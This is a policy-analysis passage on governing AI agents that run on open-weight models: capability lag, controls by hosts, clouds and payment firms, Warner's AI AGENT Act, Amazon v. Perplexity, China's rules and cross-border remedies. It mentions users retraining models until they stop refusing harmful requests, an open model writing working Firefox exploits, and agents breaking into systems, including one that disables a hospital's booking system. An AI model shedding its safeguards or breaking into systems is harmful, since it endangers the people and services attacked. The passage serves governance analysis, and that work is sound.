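Suppose the Lisbon traveller stops using the travel agency's assistant and runs an agent at home on a downloaded model. The model's developer cannot see that the agent is holding rooms at two guesthouses, nor can it shut the agent down. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a better version but cannot make the traveller install it.

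Users can also run open-weight models without the developer's safeguards. The download does not include the filters and monitors that a company runs on its own servers, and a user can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

The same independence can help defenders, as it helped Hugging Face analyse the July attack. A ban on open-weight models would have slowed that investigation without stopping the attack, which ran on closed models.

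### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are months behind the leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's running collection of measurements, put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months on 16 October 2026. The best open-weight model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. An analysis that Epoch AI published in May found that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An estimate from October 2025 was around three months, so open models have improved quickly without catching up.

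A model that trails the leaders can still be good enough for particular jobs, including some harmful ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and another open-weight model, Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. In a test that Epoch AI reported on 29 October, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes faster, which works no matter who runs the model.

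### Who else can see or stop an agent?

Even an agent on a home computer usually needs other companies' services, and those companies can refuse it.

| Who | What they can see | What they can refuse | Cost to privacy and competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model host, such as Hugging Face | Who uploads a model and, if downloads require an account, who takes a copy | To publish a model, or to give it to anonymous users | A record of who uses which model; small developers depend on a few hosts |
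| Cloud or computing provider | Who pays, how much computing power they use and which addresses their machines contact | To rent out machines, or to keep a suspicious one running | Closer inspection would expose customers' data; the largest providers also sell AI models of their own |
| Payment firm | Payer, merchant, amount and time | A payment or an account | A detailed record of purchases; some honest customers lose access |
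| Website or other online service | What the agent does on the site | Entry, or particular actions | Visitors lose anonymity; a site can shut out competitors |

A site that hosts open-weight models has its main chance to act before the first download, because people keep their copies even if the site later removes the model. Cloud providers can act for longer, because the largest models need more computing power than most people own. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year earlier or less. A cloud provider's control over any given ability may therefore not last much more than a year.

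Payment firms can limit an agent's spending wherever its model runs. Senator Mark Warner has asked the Treasury to develop rules for agents in financial services, where they could access bank accounts and payment tools, according to Biometric Update's *US senators draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

These controls work better for governing ordinary commerce than for preventing break-ins. An agent needs the airline and the card issuer to cooperate when it buys a ticket, but it can enter a server with stolen credentials without such cooperation, so the victim has to rely on its own security.

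### The AI AGENT Act and the right to send an agent

Giving websites the power to refuse agents also lets them refuse competitors' agents. Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft from June, tries to separate the two kinds of refusal. It would let people appoint an agent to shop, post and change settings for them on large online platforms "on the same terms as a user". A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. A major booking site might have to admit a traveller's agent, but a guesthouse's own website would not.

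Under the draft, a platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered with the FTC, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or if the customer had withdrawn consent. The platform could also set reasonable privacy and security standards. If it refused an agent under those standards, it would have to report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider its reasons and 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal, and the FTC could grant access if the refusal was arbitrary. Platforms could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to their costs and risks.

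In return, agents would owe their users loyalty. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and buying non-refundable flights before looking for a room might breach that duty. It would need the user's specific permission to delegate its authority to another company's agent, which would owe the user the same duties.

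*AI AGENT Act*, Senator Warner's summary of the bill, presents it as a way for start-ups to compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies. The draft would also help control agents, though its supporters rarely stress this. It counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so the traveller with the downloaded model would have to register too. A provider abroad would face the same choice between registering and having no right of entry. The FTC could therefore reach some open-weight and foreign agents without help from the model's developer. However, people would have to identify themselves to a federal agency before their own software could shop for them, though the FTC could accept a simple self-declaration.

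The main weakness is that an agent does not have to use the official access channel. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that operate a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. The bill also does not settle when an agent's purchase legally binds its user, or when a seller's persuasion of an agent becomes manipulation. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* adds that the privacy and security protections this access depends on do not exist yet. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

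### Amazon's attempt to keep agents out

Perplexity's Comet browser contains such an agent. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself, and a trial court barred it from Amazon customers' accounts on 9 March 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that ban. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accesses" its computers, because the user accesses them, with Perplexity's help. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent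 technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

The court's reasoning fits poorly with how the assistant works. The assistant sends pictures of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to a passage of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises a brief in which a software industry association objected that the judges had overlooked this control and warned of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. The objection is good where a company's servers choose each step. With a downloaded model there may be no such company, and the court's view that the user gains access fits much better.

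*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its decision. The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint now relies on contract law instead of computer-crime law. The appeal therefore settled only whether Perplexity could keep operating in the meantime, and only under computer-crime law.

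The ruling also did not stop Amazon from blocking agents by technical means. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Perplexity has argued that Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

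Both sides have a point, and Warner's draft offers a fair way to judge their arguments. A shop has good security reasons to ask who is behind an agent and how the agent handles passwords. The shop's objection that an agent ignores its recommendations is only commercial, and the draft does not list that among the grounds for refusal.

### China's rules on agents

An American registry would not govern how a Chinese company builds or releases a model. China's own rules matter because Chinese developers produce the leading open-weight models. On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued implementation opinions on agents. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, this was the first time China had treated agents as a subject of governance in their own right.

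The official text, as translated by the China newsletter Sinocism, makes safety and controllability a minimum requirement from research through deployment. It calls for tools that can detect, block and recover from an agent's "non-compliant" behaviour, and supports mandatory standards in fields including health care, transport, media and public security. It also calls for an open, shared ecosystem and lower barriers to building agents, so it gives little sign that China plans to restrict open-weight releases.

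In July and August, a standards committee consulted on security requirements for how agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a voluntary pact. Its eight aims include ways to verify agents and stronger defences against misuse, but also faster adoption in industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

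Chinese courts add some pressure on providers. The Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, they owe more care when the software is more autonomous. This resembles negligence law elsewhere, and a claimant would face similar problems of proof.

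Beijing also treats agent companies as strategic assets. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, shortly before the May opinions it blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China can control who owns such a firm, but its standards will not bind someone in Europe who has downloaded a Chinese model.

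### When an agent crosses a border

International law fills little of this gap because it binds states but does not directly bind companies. *AI Agents & Global Governance*, an analysis by the non-profit Partnership on AI, finds that governments must already respect other states' sovereignty, prevent cross-border harm and protect human rights when they use or regulate agents. The United Nations and other bodies offer ways to complain, but enforcement is weak, liability is unclear and national rules conflict.

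Suppose somebody in one country runs an agent that disables a hospital's booking system in another. The hospital's government can press the other government to act, but to get compensation the hospital needs an order from a national court, which a court abroad may have to enforce. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime helps member countries, which do not include China or Russia, share evidence and extradite suspects. But it requires members to criminalise intentional unauthorised access, so it has the same gap as American law when nobody told the agent to break in.

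A new body may eventually help. An agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization was signed in Shanghai in July, according to a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. It is too early to know whether the organisation will deal with cases like the hospital's.

Borders are less of an obstacle when a known company is responsible. After the breach of the Medicare statistics portal, Australian officials knew which company to question. When the operator is abroad and unidentified, the practical remedy is usually to get a cloud provider, a payment firm or the affected service to cut the agent off. This can stop the agent, but it doesn't compensate anyone harmed.

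### Do duties on leading developers only move the risk?

Some critics argue that strict duties on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will drive dangerous users to open-weight models and leave honest customers with the inconvenience. This argument is persuasive for misuse filters, because a criminal blocked by one model's filters can try another model, and the number of capable open-weight models is growing.

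The argument is much less persuasive about a developer's own conduct. A duty to contain and monitor tests like OpenAI's would have reduced the risk of the July break-in without giving any criminal a reason to switch models. The argument also does not account for release, the last point at which the developer of an open-weight model can prevent misuse. The EU AI Act applies its systemic-risk duties to open-weight models too, but California's heavier duties depend on revenue, so a developer that gives its models away may earn too little to be subject to them.

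Defenders of the duties reply that the most capable models come first from a few firms, so everyone else has time to prepare. Epoch's figures support this, but the time is short. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cyber capability, one will match it in January or February 2027. GPT-5.6 Sol alone did not cause most of the damage at Hugging Face, so matching it would not by itself make a similar attack easy.

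In half a year, a software company can fix known flaws and speed up its delivery of updates, but a legislature can rarely pass a law. Defenders can use the time only if they know what is coming, and they cannot learn that from system cards that cover only released models. If developers had to disclose the abilities of their internal models, defenders could start preparing before a closed model is released and well before an open-weight model could match it.
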